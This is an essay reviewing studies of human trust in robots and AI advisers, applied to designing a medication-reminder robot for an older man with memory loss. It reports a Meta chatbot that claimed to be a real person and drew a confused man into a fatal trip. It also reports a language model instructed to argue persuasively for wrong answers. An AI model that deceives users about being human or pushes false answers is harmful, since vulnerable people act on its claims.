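Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes an experiment with 42 volunteers, mostly college students, who did not know its purpose. Each followed a machine labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", steered by a hidden researcher. For some volunteers, the robot entered the wrong room and circled twice before reaching the right one. For several others, it stopped, and an experimenter said it had broken down. While each volunteer read an article behind a closed door, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteer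 opened the door, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway the volunteer had come in by.

In the main experiment, all 26 participants followed the robot, although half had seen it perform badly. Across all 42 volunteers, 27 of the 29 who had seen the robot fail followed it or stood by it, as did all 13 who had not (Wagner, Robinette and Howard, 2018, *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon*). Some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture. The researchers had expected the opposite, because in their earlier online simulations of an emergency, a single failure had halved people's willingness to follow the robot again.

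The volunteers may have trusted the experimenters more than the robot. Several told the researchers they thought the danger was part of the experiment, and others saw and smelled the smoke but did not feel in immediate danger. A student can reasonably assume that a university will keep its volunteers safe, whatever the robot does. Wagner and colleagues also found that many people did not notice the exit sign, so they may not have realised they had a choice. When asked, 81% said following the robot meant they trusted it, but the researchers suspect that people inferred this from what they had just done.

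It is also unclear how bad the robot's advice was. A robot that gets lost on the way to a meeting room may still be able to lead people to an exit, and the back exit was a real one. Only the blocked room was plainly a poor choice when people had to decide. It would have helped to have a cardboard arrow guide another group, because if just as many people had followed the arrow, the robot itself would explain little of their behaviour.

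*Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023) later found similar compliance. In an experiment with 112 people, about 95% followed a robot to a distant, less familiar exit after an unexpected smoke alarm. The earlier result is therefore unlikely to be a fluke, but these people were in an experiment too and may have counted on the researchers to protect them.

The man in the kitchen has no experimenter to rely on, but he may similarly assume that his daughter or his doctor would never have given him a robot that makes mistakes. His daughter can find out by asking him why he believes the robot.

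### When a robot contradicts a memory

The experiment in *Who Should I Believe?* is closer to the man's situation. Its 176 online participants, whose average age was 41, watched a video of Furhat, a talking robot head, acting as a family health assistant. The robot said it was 4 PM and time for the user's medicine, but the user remembered the medicine being due at 5 PM. Asked to imagine being that user, 113 participants chose the robot's time, 53 chose the remembered time, nine chose something else, and one would not take the medicine.

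The researchers varied how much the robot explained and how sociable it was. The more transparent robot gave details from its records, including that someone had updated the schedule on an iPad through the family's shared account. The more sociable one greeted the user, recalled earlier conversations and gestured as it spoke. Among participants who chose one of the two times, the share who followed the robot was:

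| | High | Low |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 63% | 73% |
| Sociability | 74% | 62% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to show that these features make no difference. Each difference has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so the explanation could have reduced compliance by as much as 25 points or increased it slightly.

The researchers interpret the preference for the robot's time as a tendency towards over-trust, partly because significantly more than half of the participants chose it. But the video never settles whether the medicine was due at four or at five, and half is the wrong standard. Suppose that the robot's schedule is right 95% of the time and the user's memory 80% of the time, that their errors are unrelated, and that one of them is right on this occasion. The chance that it is the robot is:

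(0.95 × 0.20) / (0.95 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80) = 0.83

If both mistakes are equally harmful, everyone who accepted these figures should choose the robot's time. If the user's memory is right only 60% of the time, the chance that the robot is right rises to 93%. Following the robot therefore makes more sense for a man with memory loss than for the people who watched the video, even though he is less able to catch its mistakes.

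The participants' explanations are better evidence of over-trust. Of the 63 who thought the user had probably misremembered or made some other mistake, 55 followed the robot, which is consistent with their explanation. But 16 of the 35 who blamed the robot also followed it, as did 12 of the 35 who thought someone else had changed its information. So 28 of these 70 people acted on a time they had reason to doubt. Some may have had a good reason to follow it, since taking a tablet an hour early is often harmless and a relative might have changed the schedule on a doctor's orders. Participants also chose a time before they explained the discrepancy, so their doubts may have come afterwards.

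Transparency did change whom people blamed. With the less transparent robot, 50% of participants blamed the user for the discrepancy, versus 22% when the robot explained itself. The share who thought someone else had altered the information rose from 5% to 35% when the robot explained itself. A robot that gives no reasons may encourage forgetful people to blame their own memory for its mistakes.

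The researchers could turn this into a test of over-trust by showing the pharmacy label in the video, with 5 PM printed on it. Viewers who read the label and still chose 4 PM would be trusting the robot too much.

### Advice that is known to be wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* by using questions with known answers. Three of their four experiments tested undergraduates (123, 128 and 420 people, about 21 years old on average), and the other tested 386 online adults with an average age of 37. They did not select anyone for being old, ill or dependent.

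Participants answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, each with two possible answers, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser. In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer whether or not it was correct. During the first four conversations, a "helpful" adviser always argued for the correct answer and an "unhelpful" one always argued for the wrong answer. The fifth conversation tested how this record affected people's reliance on the adviser.

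In the first experiment, participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, the helpful assistant persuaded people 95% of the time and the unhelpful one 61%. In the second experiment, participants never learned the correct answers, and the figures were 90% and 89%. Without feedback, giving four wrong answers in a row did not measurably reduce how often the unhelpful assistant persuaded people.

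These two experiments made persuasion easy because the fifth question was one that people had been very unsure about. The third was stricter. Its final question was the one each person had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. The share of people who gave up their correct answer was:

| Assistant's record in the first four conversations | With feedback | Without feedback |
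|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

The gap between 38% and 48% could easily be chance, so the experiment does not show that people prefer bad advisers. The 67% is more important for care, because all of those people gave up a correct answer for a wrong one. So although people followed the reliable assistant more than the unreliable one, this is not a sign of good calibration. The feedback had taught them which assistant was generally reliable, but it did not help them recognise that assistant's first mistake.

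The kitchen robot could create the same problem by being right most of the time. If the daughter confirms 19 correct reminders, her father has good reason to trust the robot more, but he may then be less likely to question the twentieth.

The students were somewhat sensitive to bad advice. In the first conversation, before the assistant had a track record, 84% of people in the first two experiments accepted its answer when it disagreed with them and was right, compared with 57% when it disagreed and was wrong. In the second experiment they also rated the helpful assistant as wrong less often than the unhelpful one. But by the final conversation they followed both equally, so a questionnaire alone would have made them look better calibrated than they were.

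The man in the kitchen probably lacks feedback too, because he seldom learns whether a reminder was right. The percentages don't apply to him, since his robot hasn't been instructed to mislead him and he may be more or less sceptical than a student. The benefit of feedback may apply to him least, because the students only had to remember four corrections from a single session, and he might not manage that.

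### Why people follow wrong advice

Fluent conversation is part of the explanation. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, a one-line message with the supposedly correct answer persuaded 17% of the participants who saw only that message, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. In the fourth experiment, where everyone received feedback, people ended up with the adviser's answer in 83% of conversations with GPT-5 and 65% of those with another participant. GPT-5's messages were about four times as long as the human advisers'. It had this advantage even though 94% of the people who talked with it correctly judged it to be an AI.

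People also seem to reveal their doubts in a way that a language model does not. In the final conversation, human advisers persuaded others of a false answer 33% of the time, and only 26% of the time if they had rejected that answer themselves. GPT-5 succeeded with false answers 63% of the time. In *Why we believe chatbots*, Jaidka and Cai (2026) point out that standard tests of language models reward a confident guess over an admission of uncertainty, so wrong answers may sound as assured as right ones. They also cite older research in which people judged statements more truthful when the font was easy to read. Older adults who have learned to notice when people hesitate may therefore get no warning when a chatbot is wrong.

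People also defer to a machine that appears competent. The evacuation researchers suggested that their robot had become an "authority figure". Wagner and colleagues describe two other experiments that support this. In one, a robot asked students to let it into a locked dormitory. Of the 15 who recognised that it might be carrying a bomb, 13 let it in. In the other, people followed a robot's instruction to throw books in the trash when it was in the room, but not when it spoke over a video link. A robot on the kitchen counter may therefore be harder to refuse than an app that gives the same advice.

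People who doubt their memory give in to a machine more easily. *Looking for Age Differences in Self-Driving Vehicles* reports that older adults tend to rely too much on imperfect automation, and suggests that limits on working memory may explain this. These limits can make it harder to recognise an error, connect it with earlier ones, and think of an alternative. Yet in opinion surveys, older adults were more negative about self-driving cars than younger adults were. An older person may therefore say they dislike robots and still rely on one too much.

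Older people can notice errors that are easy to see. *The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians’ Trust* tested displays that automated vehicles use to signal to pedestrians. Average trust across both age groups rose from 4.75 to 5.32 after the display had worked properly, then fell to 4.04 after malfunctions. Elderly participants trusted the display more overall than younger ones (5.17 against 4.29). The kitchen robot's errors are more dangerous partly because there is no visible sign of them when they happen.

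People do not always check even when they can. According to Jaidka and Cai, a study tracking 900 US adults found that they clicked on a source in an AI-generated search summary in only 1% of visits. Many of those searches were probably trivial, so the low rate does not prove over-trust, but it does suggest that a source link will seldom protect someone who sees no reason to doubt the answer.

### The man who asked a chatbot whether it was real

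Thongbue Wongbandue, who died in 2025 after setting out to meet the Meta chatbot Big sis Billie, had doubts. Horwitz based his Reuters account on the roughly thousand-word transcript and interviews with the family. Wongbandue had been having bouts of confusion, and his wife had booked a dementia screening, but the first appointment was three months away. He told the chatbot, in often garbled messages, that he had had a stroke and was confused.

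Wongbandue trusted the chatbot too much, since the woman he hoped to meet did not exist. It is harder to say whether he could have noticed. The letters "AI" appeared in small type under the character's name, but a blue check mark, which Meta uses to signal that a profile is authentic, appeared beside it. The chatbot said it was a 20-minute drive away in New Jersey and later gave an address in New York City. A healthy reader might have noticed the contradiction. Wongbandue sensed that something was odd, but he raised his doubts with the chatbot itself.

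His family didn't know about the chatbot, so they could only try to stop the trip. His wife hid his phone, and the police said the most they could do was persuade him to carry a tracking tag.

One death shows that this kind of harm can happen, and that neither a label nor asking the system directly reliably prevents it. Nobody can be sure that an honest answer would have stopped him, though his daughter believes it probably would have. He might also have gone to meet a human stranger who wrote the same messages. Four months after his death, a Reuters reporter found that Big sis Billie and other Meta characters were still suggesting meetings and claiming to be real people. The chatbot's behaviour was therefore not an isolated malfunction, although this does not show how often users believe it.

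It helps a carer to know who the person would ask if he doubted a system. If he would ask only the system itself, he has no independent check on it, however sceptical he is.

### Testing patients safely

A test for patients should have a known right answer, a way to check it, and no serious consequences if they get it wrong. Television announcements from a spare robot meet these conditions.

A test for the man in the kitchen could run over ten afternoons. Each day the spare robot announces what is on television at four o'clock, and on three days it is wrong. A large-print programme guide lies on the table. Before the first announcement, the tester asks him to look something up in the guide to make sure he can read and use it. She stays out of the room while the robot speaks, because he might otherwise rely on her to correct it, as the evacuation volunteers may have relied on the researchers.

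*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of studies of how people respond to AI errors, treats scepticism, verification and reliance as separate responses. The tester should record them separately too, because a person can doubt the robot without checking it, or check it and still follow it:

| After a wrong announcement, he | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Follows the robot without looking at the guide | He trusts it too much, or has forgotten the guide |
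| Reads the guide correctly but follows the robot | He trusts it too much |
| Reads the guide and goes by it | He can correct the robot when he has the means |
| Does nothing | He may not have heard, or may not want to watch television |

If he never looks at the guide, the tester can point to it before the next announcement. If he then checks it, a reminder to look would probably help him more than a warning about robots.

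Three wrong announcements are enough to reveal a problem but too few to measure how large it is. If he follows all three, the 95% confidence interval for how often he would follow a wrong announcement runs from 29% to 100%. The result may also not apply to medicines, because he may be more careful when his health is at stake, or less confident about contradicting the robot. The tester should repeat the test after some months, since dependence can build up.

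Consent needs more care than it did with students. Jones and colleagues told participants beforehand that the study involved some deception, warned them that the adviser might be wrong, and gave them a full list of correct answers at the end. A person with dementia may forget the warning and be unable to use the list. The tester should correct each error within minutes, agree the plan beforehand with the patient and whoever helps them make decisions, and stop if the patient becomes upset. In a research study, an ethics committee should approve the plan first.

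The tester can also avoid deception by telling the man that the robot will make some mistakes and asking him to catch them. This measures his ability to catch errors under the best conditions, so it can't show how trusting he is on an ordinary day. But if he misses most of the errors while looking for them, he will almost certainly miss them when he isn't, and someone else needs to check his reminders.

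### What too little trust costs

Ignoring a robot can do more harm than relying on it, so a carer who has read about over-trust should not be relieved when a patient ignores one. In the daughter's record of 200 reminders, her father missed four doses and took eight double doses with the robot's help. If he had relied on memory alone, he would have missed 40 and doubled five. Without the robot, he would therefore have taken three fewer double doses but missed 36 more doses. That would have been worse for him unless a double dose is more than 12 times as harmful as a missed one, which may be true of some medicines.

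Research cited in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* indicates that people often underestimate how reliable an imperfect machine is. The paper suggests that one reason may be the perfect automation schema, the expectation that a machine makes no errors, which leads people to overreact to the first one. Some people stick to their own view even without a bad experience. In the first conversations in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, 16% of participants who had answered wrongly kept their answer after the assistant argued for the right one.

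Sometimes the carer distrusts the machine. If a daughter switches off her father's reminders because she distrusts them, he loses their help whatever he thinks of them. *Mapping ethical issues in the use of smart home health technologies*, a systematic review, found 18 articles that discussed trust. Older people and carers often trusted technology less than human care, and some carers worried about leaving an older person alone with it. Other studies found older people who considered technology safer and more reliable than humans.

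Ignored alarms need a different analysis because the distrust behind them may be accurate. Suppose a fall detector gives two false alarms a week, and its owner has two real falls a year. Only two of the 106 alarms in a year are real, so a neighbour who assumes the next one is false will be right about 98% of the time. He should still phone, because a call takes two minutes and someone who has fallen could lie on the floor all night. If he ignores the alarm, his trust matches the detector's performance, but his behaviour is dangerous. Telling him to trust the detector more would give him a false belief, which he would probably lose within a week. Reducing the number of false alarms would help more. Hospitals have the same problem. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* reports that frequent, unspecific alerts can lead to alert fatigue and low trust.

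Under-trust is harder to find than over-trust because help that nobody uses leaves few traces. A log can show that the man dismissed a correct reminder, but not that he decided against asking a question about his tablets. The daughter can look for indirect signs, such as whether he rings her to confirm every reminder, turns the volume down, or unplugs the robot when she leaves. She should also find out what he does instead. If he keeps a paper chart and the tablet count shows that it works, he loses very little by not relying on the robot.

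### Telling under-trust from a reasonable refusal

A refusal shows under-trust only if the person thinks the system performs worse than it does. The daughter can ask her father whether he would take the tablet if he were certain the reminder was right. If he says yes, he doubts the robot, and she can compare his doubts with its record. If he says no, he has some other reason for refusing, and trusting the robot more would not change his mind.

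| What he does | Under-trust | Reasonable refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Dismisses a correct reminder | He thinks reminders are usually wrong, but the record shows they are usually right | The tablet makes him dizzy and he wants to speak to his doctor |
| Won't ask the robot about his health | He thinks it knows nothing, although a pharmacist has found its answers sound | He does not want anyone to keep a record of his questions |
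| Refuses a feeding robot | He fears it will hurt him, although it has worked safely for people with his condition | He wants company at meals |
| Switches off a fall detector | He thinks it would miss a fall, although tests in his home show that it would not | It wakes him every night for no reason |

Some reasonable refusals are still risky. A man who stops a heart medicine because it makes him dizzy needs to see his doctor soon, and may need another treatment. But he has understood the reminder, and a more persuasive robot would only make it harder for him to act on a real side effect. If he has memory loss, his daughter should ask him for his reason again on another day. A consistent reason deserves more weight than one that changes each time, because the changes may be a sign of confusion.

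People can also be right to refuse an aid because it performs poorly. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites research suggesting that once an aid's reliability falls below about 70–75%, people may do worse with it than without it. This threshold is a rough guide because it depends on how well the person manages alone. A man who remembers nearly every dose of his medication can sensibly reject an unreliable reminder that would still help someone who forgets half of their doses.

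The hardest case is a man who refuses a reliable robot because he cannot check it. Jaidka and Cai describe such distrust as protective but add that it can cut people off from useful help. Because the robot is reliable, he trusts it too little, but he has no evidence that would justify trusting it more. His daughter could count the tablets with him each Sunday and compare the count with the robot's log, so that he could see for himself that the robot is usually right instead of taking her word for it.

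## Designing the robot so that trust follows performance

In the daughter's record of 200 reminders, her father followed nearly all the right ones but also eight of the ten wrong ones. A useful change to the robot would make him follow fewer wrong reminders while still following almost as many right ones. If he follows fewer of both, the change has only made him more suspicious. Few design experiments count how often people follow both right and wrong advice, so their results often don't show whether a change helped people tell the two apart or only made them more suspicious.

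### Source labels and prompts to check

A designer can list sources under an AI system's answer and advise the user to check them. This should remind people, just as they are making a decision, that the answer may be wrong, and show them where to check. In *Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this on 200 people aged 60 or over in mainland China. Everyone saw screenshots of a chatbot's answers to two questions, one about a service or travel decision and one about poor sleep and tiredness. Half also saw source labels and a short note warning that the answer might be incomplete or might not suit their circumstances, and recommending that they check authoritative sources or ask a professional.

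| | Plain answer | With labels and note | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to verify (1–7) | 4.41 | 4.72 | 0.29 (0.13 to 0.46) |
| Intention to rely on the answer (1–7) | 5.03 | 4.97 | −0.11 (−0.24 to 0.03) |
| Perceived trustworthiness (1–7) | 5.39 | 5.20 | −0.20 (−0.38 to −0.02) |
| Mental effort (0–10) | 3.96 | 3.56 | −0.35 (−0.76 to 0.07) |
| Opened the source information | 27% | 42% | Odds ratio 1.76 (0.95 to 3.27) |

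People who saw the note intended to check slightly more, but their intention to rely on the answer did not change significantly. Some of the increase may be people repeating the note's advice, because it told them to consult authoritative sources and the questionnaire then asked whether they would. Opening the source information is better evidence because it is an action rather than a stated intention. The 15-point difference in opening it is encouraging, but the adjusted interval is compatible with no effect. Opening it also took only one tap, and Yu and colleagues treat it as a sign of curiosity, not of real checking.

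The labels did not verify the answers. They had names such as "authoritative source A", which the researchers kept generic so that nobody would mistake them for real citations. Such labels would be dangerous on a product sold to patients, because they would look the same under a false answer. A usable label would lead to a document the man can read, such as the leaflet for his tablets, and the system would omit the label when it had no such document. Even a real citation can mislead people who take it as proof without opening it.

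Static screenshots also make the task easier than a conversation, where people must think of follow-up questions and decide what to do. A quarter of those shown the labels did not report noticing them. About a third of all participants had help from a relative or interviewer, who sometimes read the screen aloud, so a few people in effect received a spoken warning. Among the 134 who answered alone, the estimated rise in intention to verify was 0.22, with an interval that just included zero.

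Yu and colleagues also report better trust calibration, using an index they devised themselves. It subtracts a person's intention to verify from their intention to rely, after putting both on a common scale. Dividing each change by its standard deviation shows where the improvement came from:

- Intention to verify rose by 0.31/0.63 = 0.49.
- Intention to rely fell by 0.06/0.56 = 0.11.

So about four-fifths of the improvement comes from counting the rise in intention to verify a second time. The index also leaves out the system's performance. All the answers were sound, so someone who became wrongly suspicious of them would score as better calibrated. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Someone would have to repeat the trial with some wrong answers to find out whether the note helps older people reject bad advice.

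### Warnings that apply to everything

A longer warning can lower trust more than a short one. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* reports an experiment in which 500 US adults, only 24 of them 65 or older, saw either the usual one-line disclaimer or a series of cards that explained the risks with example conversations. Average trust in AI for health information was 3.13 out of 5 with the disclaimer and 2.73 with the cards. Cards about health risks lowered trust more than cards about general risks.

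The cards did not make people more confident about when to use AI. Many wrote afterwards that they should verify important information, but few said what they would verify or how. Among people who saw only the disclaimer, those who knew least about language models trusted them most. The cards brought the trust of people who knew little closer to that of people who knew more. This was probably an improvement, but the experiment did not test whether anyone became better at telling good answers from bad.

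A warning that accompanies every answer cannot help with that, and neither can routine advice to see a professional. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) tested 41 language models on questions about mental health, and 95% of the responses to patients and carers recommended consulting a professional. A patient who gets this advice almost every time cannot use it to tell which problems are urgent.

Constant caution can also affect treatment. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave randomly chosen patients access to a chatbot before their appointments, in an experiment covering more than 10,000 outpatient visits at a Chinese hospital. The chatbot attached cautions to 88% of its mentions of antibiotics but recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. Access reduced the share of visits that ended in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, although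 only 17% of the patients offered the chatbot used it. Patients with access also said they were less willing to follow medical advice, though they bought their medicines about as often as before. Some of the avoided prescriptions may have been unnecessary, but a pill reminder deals with medicines a doctor has already decided the man needs. If it warned him about side effects at every dose, he might start skipping doses.

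Disclaimers have less predictable effects. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 adults, mostly from Germany, Britain and Switzerland, 15 short conversations with a chatbot about problems such as chest pain and heartburn. The researchers judged ten of the chatbot's answers accurate and five inaccurate. Depending on the conversation, between 50% and 89% of participants said they would seek a second opinion when there was a disclaimer, compared with 41% to about 88% when there wasn't. In one conversation, the chatbot claimed that heartburn is never dangerous and then added a disclaimer. Most people wanted a second opinion, but 77% also disagreed that the advice was accurate, so they may have wanted one even without the disclaimer.

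Tentative wording did not convey doubt either. Participants rated how confident the chatbot sounded from 1 to 7, and averaging their ratings across the conversations gives:

| | Confident wording | Tentative wording |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate answers | 5.39 | 5.33 |
| Inaccurate answers | 4.01 | 4.10 |

Readers thought the chatbot sounded more confident when it was right, however it worded its answer. People may hear confidence in advice they already agree with. More than a third accepted a tentative answer that blamed a headache with disturbed vision on eye strain or dehydration. The conversations differed in more than their wording, and everyone read them in the same order, so these averages are only suggestive. Still, a designer should not assume that a robot will sound less certain to the man if it says "you have probably taken it" instead of "you have taken it".

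A disclaimer may even raise trust. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), a survey of 52 mostly well-educated people, found that some took disclaimers as a sign of honesty.

### Expressing doubt in the right place

A warning can help people distinguish good advice from bad if it appears mainly on the bad advice. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested this with a puzzle in which an AI system places pieces by following instructions from someone who cannot see its board. In the study, 210 people read recorded exchanges and judged whether the system had chosen the intended piece. When the system used its original messages, people accepted 78% of the wrong placements and could not tell right placements from wrong ones. The researchers then had the system describe each piece precisely and express doubt only when it had chosen wrongly.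 With these messages, people accepted 36% of the wrong placements and 74% of the right ones.

This is the pattern the daughter wants, but the researchers could place the doubts correctly only because they knew the answers. They also tried placing them according to the model's own uncertainty, which identified errors barely better than chance. Those doubts could do more harm than good, because people deferred to them without making better decisions.

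*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* found similar problems with medical questions. Its 192 participants answered eight difficult questions with help from an AI system that was wrong on four of them. When the system shaded individual words according to its uncertainty, people agreed with it more often, perhaps because the unshaded words looked as if someone had checked them. When it rated each step of its reasoning, people did less checking of their own, such as searching the web. None of the displays reliably improved their accuracy.

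The pill reminder's errors may be easier to predict than a language model's, because its maker can find out when the sensor fails, which might be when the battery is low or the lid is ajar. Suppose the robot adds an extra warning to 20 of the 200 reminders. If it picks them at random, it will flag one of the ten wrong reminders on average. If it picks them using the known conditions for failure, it might flag eight of the wrong ones without giving the man any more warnings. The maker should use past records to measure how many wrong reminders the warning would catch before adding it to the robot.

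### Explaining a reminder

If a robot explains why it gives a reminder, the user can judge whether the reminder is a good one. In *Tell Me Why, When, and How*, Mathur, Rahman and Desai (2026) studied what such an explanation should cite and how it should sound. They showed 140 older adults in the United States (average age 66) illustrated stories in which a voice assistant called Robin reminds or alerts an older man who lives alone. Robin explains itself by citing either earlier conversations with him or current sensor readings. Each participant heard one of four versions of Robin: warm, blunt, lively or reserved.

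The warm version scored higher than the blunt one on six of seven ratings, including trust, but seemed no more intelligent. For routine reminders, the type of evidence Robin cited made no detectable difference. In emergencies, citing sensor readings raised trust by 0.25 points on a five-point scale. The effect of the evidence also depended on Robin's manner. When the reserved version cited sensor readings instead of conversations, trust rose by 0.31 points, while trust in the lively version hardly changed (−0.03). No combination of evidence and manner was best in every context.

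Robin never made a mistake in these stories, and the participants watched without having to act, so their ratings show only which explanations they liked. Citing a sensor reading might make a false alarm as convincing as a real one. In the earlier experiment with a robot that contradicted a user's memory, explanations changed whom people blamed but did not reliably change whom they followed.

Sensor evidence does have a practical advantage for the man in the kitchen. If the robot says that the lid of the evening compartment has not opened, he can go and look, but if it says that he told it he takes his tablet after supper, he has to remember the conversation. But the explanation must report only what the sensor detects, because a closed lid doesn't prove that he has not taken a tablet.

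Politeness is worth keeping even though it doesn't help users judge the sensor. Participants called the blunt version of Robin rude and condescending, and a man who feels scolded four times a day may unplug the robot.

### A manner that fits the robot's ability

A friendly manner can lead people to accept a robot's advice without judging it for themselves. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) tested chatbots with community health workers in India. In ambiguous cases, the workers followed 97% of the correct answers and 100% of the incorrect answers from a chatbot that presented itself as a friendly colleague. A version styled as the health department helped them resist incorrect advice. Unlike these health workers, however, a patient who defers to officials might find incorrect advice harder to resist when it comes in an official voice. For a pill reminder, a plain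 manner that claims neither friendship nor authority seems safer, but this would need testing.

*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a robot's appearance and behaviour should match what it can do, and that new users should learn its limits in a structured first session. It also recommends asking users what they expect of the robot, comparing their answers with its measured performance, and recording overestimates and underestimates separately. In the paper's example, a robot hands a cup of water to an elderly hospital patient. If the patient expects the contact to be rougher than it is, staff can offer a demonstration. The researchers have not yet tested these proposals.

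A first session in the kitchen could use an empty pillbox. The daughter opens several compartments, and the robot registers each one correctly. She then opens one in a way the sensor misses, and her father hears the robot say it is still closed. He needs to see the successes too, or he may conclude that the robot is useless. He may forget the session within a week, so she should repeat it and leave a card on the box as a reminder that the sensor can miss an open lid.

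After that, he needs ground-truth feedback, meaning information from a source other than the robot about whether it was right. In experiments cited by Poelitz and colleagues, Rechkemmer and Yin found that whether people accept a system's answers depends more on the accuracy they observe than on the confidence it states. The Sunday tablet count can provide this feedback, but an overall score is not enough. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, feedback did not help students recognise a reliable assistant's first mistake. The daughter should therefore tell her father what went wrong as well as how often. She could say, "The robot missed the lid on Thursday, and the compartment was already empty," so that he knows what to look for next time.

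### Declining, handing over and asking for confirmation

A designer can also prevent some over-trust by limiting the robot to asking questions rather than giving advice, which leaves the decision with the user. *Trust by Design* (Hassan, Aboromi and Unkelos-Shpigel, 2026) describes a chatbot of this kind, built to help students reflect on their emotions. In a pilot with four participants, the three who had the questioning dialogue rated their experience more highly than the one who did not, but nobody measured reliance. One student remarked that "you're talking with someone real". Hassan and colleagues interpret this as a sign that users understood the system's limits, but it could just as well indicate over-trust.

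Open questions would work badly in the kitchen, because asking a man with memory loss what he remembers makes him rely on the memory that failed him. He can more easily answer a question about something in front of him, such as whether there is a tablet in the Sunday evening compartment. The maker should program this question as a fixed step. Poelitz and colleagues found that three language models asked for clarification on between 3.5% and 16.7% of instructions in the puzzle, even though the models were often wrong.

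Other questions should go to a person. If he asks whether to stop a medicine, double it or combine it with another, the robot should decline to answer and ring the pharmacist. It should also pass on his question, because he may have forgotten it by the time someone picks up. This fails if the pharmacy is shut, or if the robot rings so often that people stop answering, as they do with false alarms. The robot therefore needs a second person to ring, and a written instruction from the pharmacist for each medicine in case nobody answers. For symptoms such as chest pain, it should call the emergency services.

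The robot can require confirmation before a risky step. Asking "Are you sure?" works poorly because a man who wrongly believes he has not taken his tablet will sincerely say yes. It is better to ask him to look into the pill compartment and report what he sees, because his answer then depends on what is there. But after weeks of four reminders a day, he may start answering without looking. His daughter can slow the growth of this habit by having the robot ask for spoken confirmation only for medicines that the pharmacist considers dangerous to take twice.

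A box that unlocks only the compartment now due would protect the user even when they aren't paying attention. If they had already emptied that compartment, they couldn't take another tablet from the box by mistake. But a jammed lock would make them miss a dose, so someone needs a key.

### A script for the medication robot

At present, the robot tells the man that he has not taken his tablet, but its only evidence is that the sensor has not registered an open lid. Under the new script, he takes only the tablet in the compartment for that day and time, and if that compartment is empty, he takes none until someone has checked.

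The robot should ask him to look in the compartment at every reminder, not only when he objects. For five of the ten wrong reminders in the daughter's record, he shared the robot's mistake and had no reason to object. When something does not match, the robot should use the longer script below.

| Situation | What the robot says | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor has registered no opening, but he thinks he has taken the tablet | "My sensor may have missed the lid, so let's check. Is there a tablet in the Sunday evening compartment?" | He looks and answers |
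| The tablet is there | "That is the tablet for this evening. Please take it now." | He takes it. If another lid has opened out of turn, the robot rings his daughter first |
| The compartment is empty | "Please don't take another one. I'm ringing your daughter." | She asks him to look on the counter, and counts the tablets when she next visits |
| The sensor has registered an opening, but he thinks he has not taken the tablet | "You opened this compartment at ten past eight. I can't tell whether you swallowed the tablet. Please don't take another one. I'm ringing your daughter." | She helps him look for the tablet, and rings the pharmacist if they find it |
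| He remembers a different time or dose | "My schedule may be out of date. I'm ringing the pharmacist to check." | The pharmacist compares the schedule with the current prescription |
| Nobody answers | The robot reads out the pharmacist's instruction for that medicine | It keeps trying both contacts |

The robot says that its sensor may be wrong but does not tell him that he is right. The robot was right in 40 of the 45 disagreements in the daughter's record, so a phrase like "you may be right" could lead him to skip tablets he needs. The robot has to direct him to the box immediately after saying that its sensor may be wrong.

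Even if the tablet is still in its compartment, he might have taken one from the wrong compartment earlier, so the script makes an exception for lids that have opened out of turn. The pharmacist also has to approve the rule against taking another tablet, because with some medicines a missed dose is more dangerous than a double one. If the robot speaks through a language model, the model should not rephrase these lines. It could easily change "the sensor has not registered the lid" to "you have not taken your tablet", which is the mistake the script is meant to correct.

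If he always checked the compartment and reported correctly, the script would catch all ten wrong reminders, because the compartment was already empty each time. The daughter would get ten calls in 50 days. If the robot instead called her whenever he disagreed with it, she would get 45 calls and still not hear about five of the wrong reminders.

### Testing the script

The first test doesn't need a patient. A tester uses an empty box to create each situation in the table, for example by covering the sensor, entering an old schedule or leaving the phone unanswered, then checks that the robot says the right line and that the call goes through. The tester should also object in different ways, since the man might say "I've done that one" without mentioning a tablet.

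The next test needs people with memory loss but should not involve pills. Each participant could have a rack of postcards, with one slot for each afternoon, and a robot that reminds them to move that day's card to a basket. The reminder would be right on most days, but on one day the robot would repeat it after the person had already moved the card. Taking the next day's card in response would be the same mistake as taking a second dose of medication.

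The researchers would randomly assign participants to three wordings. The first is the present one, in which the robot simply says that they have not moved the card. The second adds a general warning that the robot can make mistakes. The third asks them to look in the day's slot and take nothing if it is empty. For each wording, the researchers count two things:

- how many people take another card after the wrong reminder
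- how often people move the correct card after a right reminder

The third wording succeeds if it lowers the first figure without lowering the second. Comparing this wording with the general warning shows whether looking in the slot helps more than suspicion alone. If 80% of people take another card with the current wording and 40% do with the new one, researchers need about 23 people per wording to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the new wording lowers the figure only to 60%, they need about 80 per wording.

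Postcards matter less than medicines, so people may check them less carefully. Someone should sit with the man the first few times he uses the script with real tablets. If an error occurs then, that person can see whether he follows the rule when it matters.

### The burden of checking

People have to do all this checking because they have trouble remembering or concentrating, which may also make them the least able to do it. They have to look in the box, read a label and answer a question four times a day, whereas someone with a good memory could ignore most of the script.

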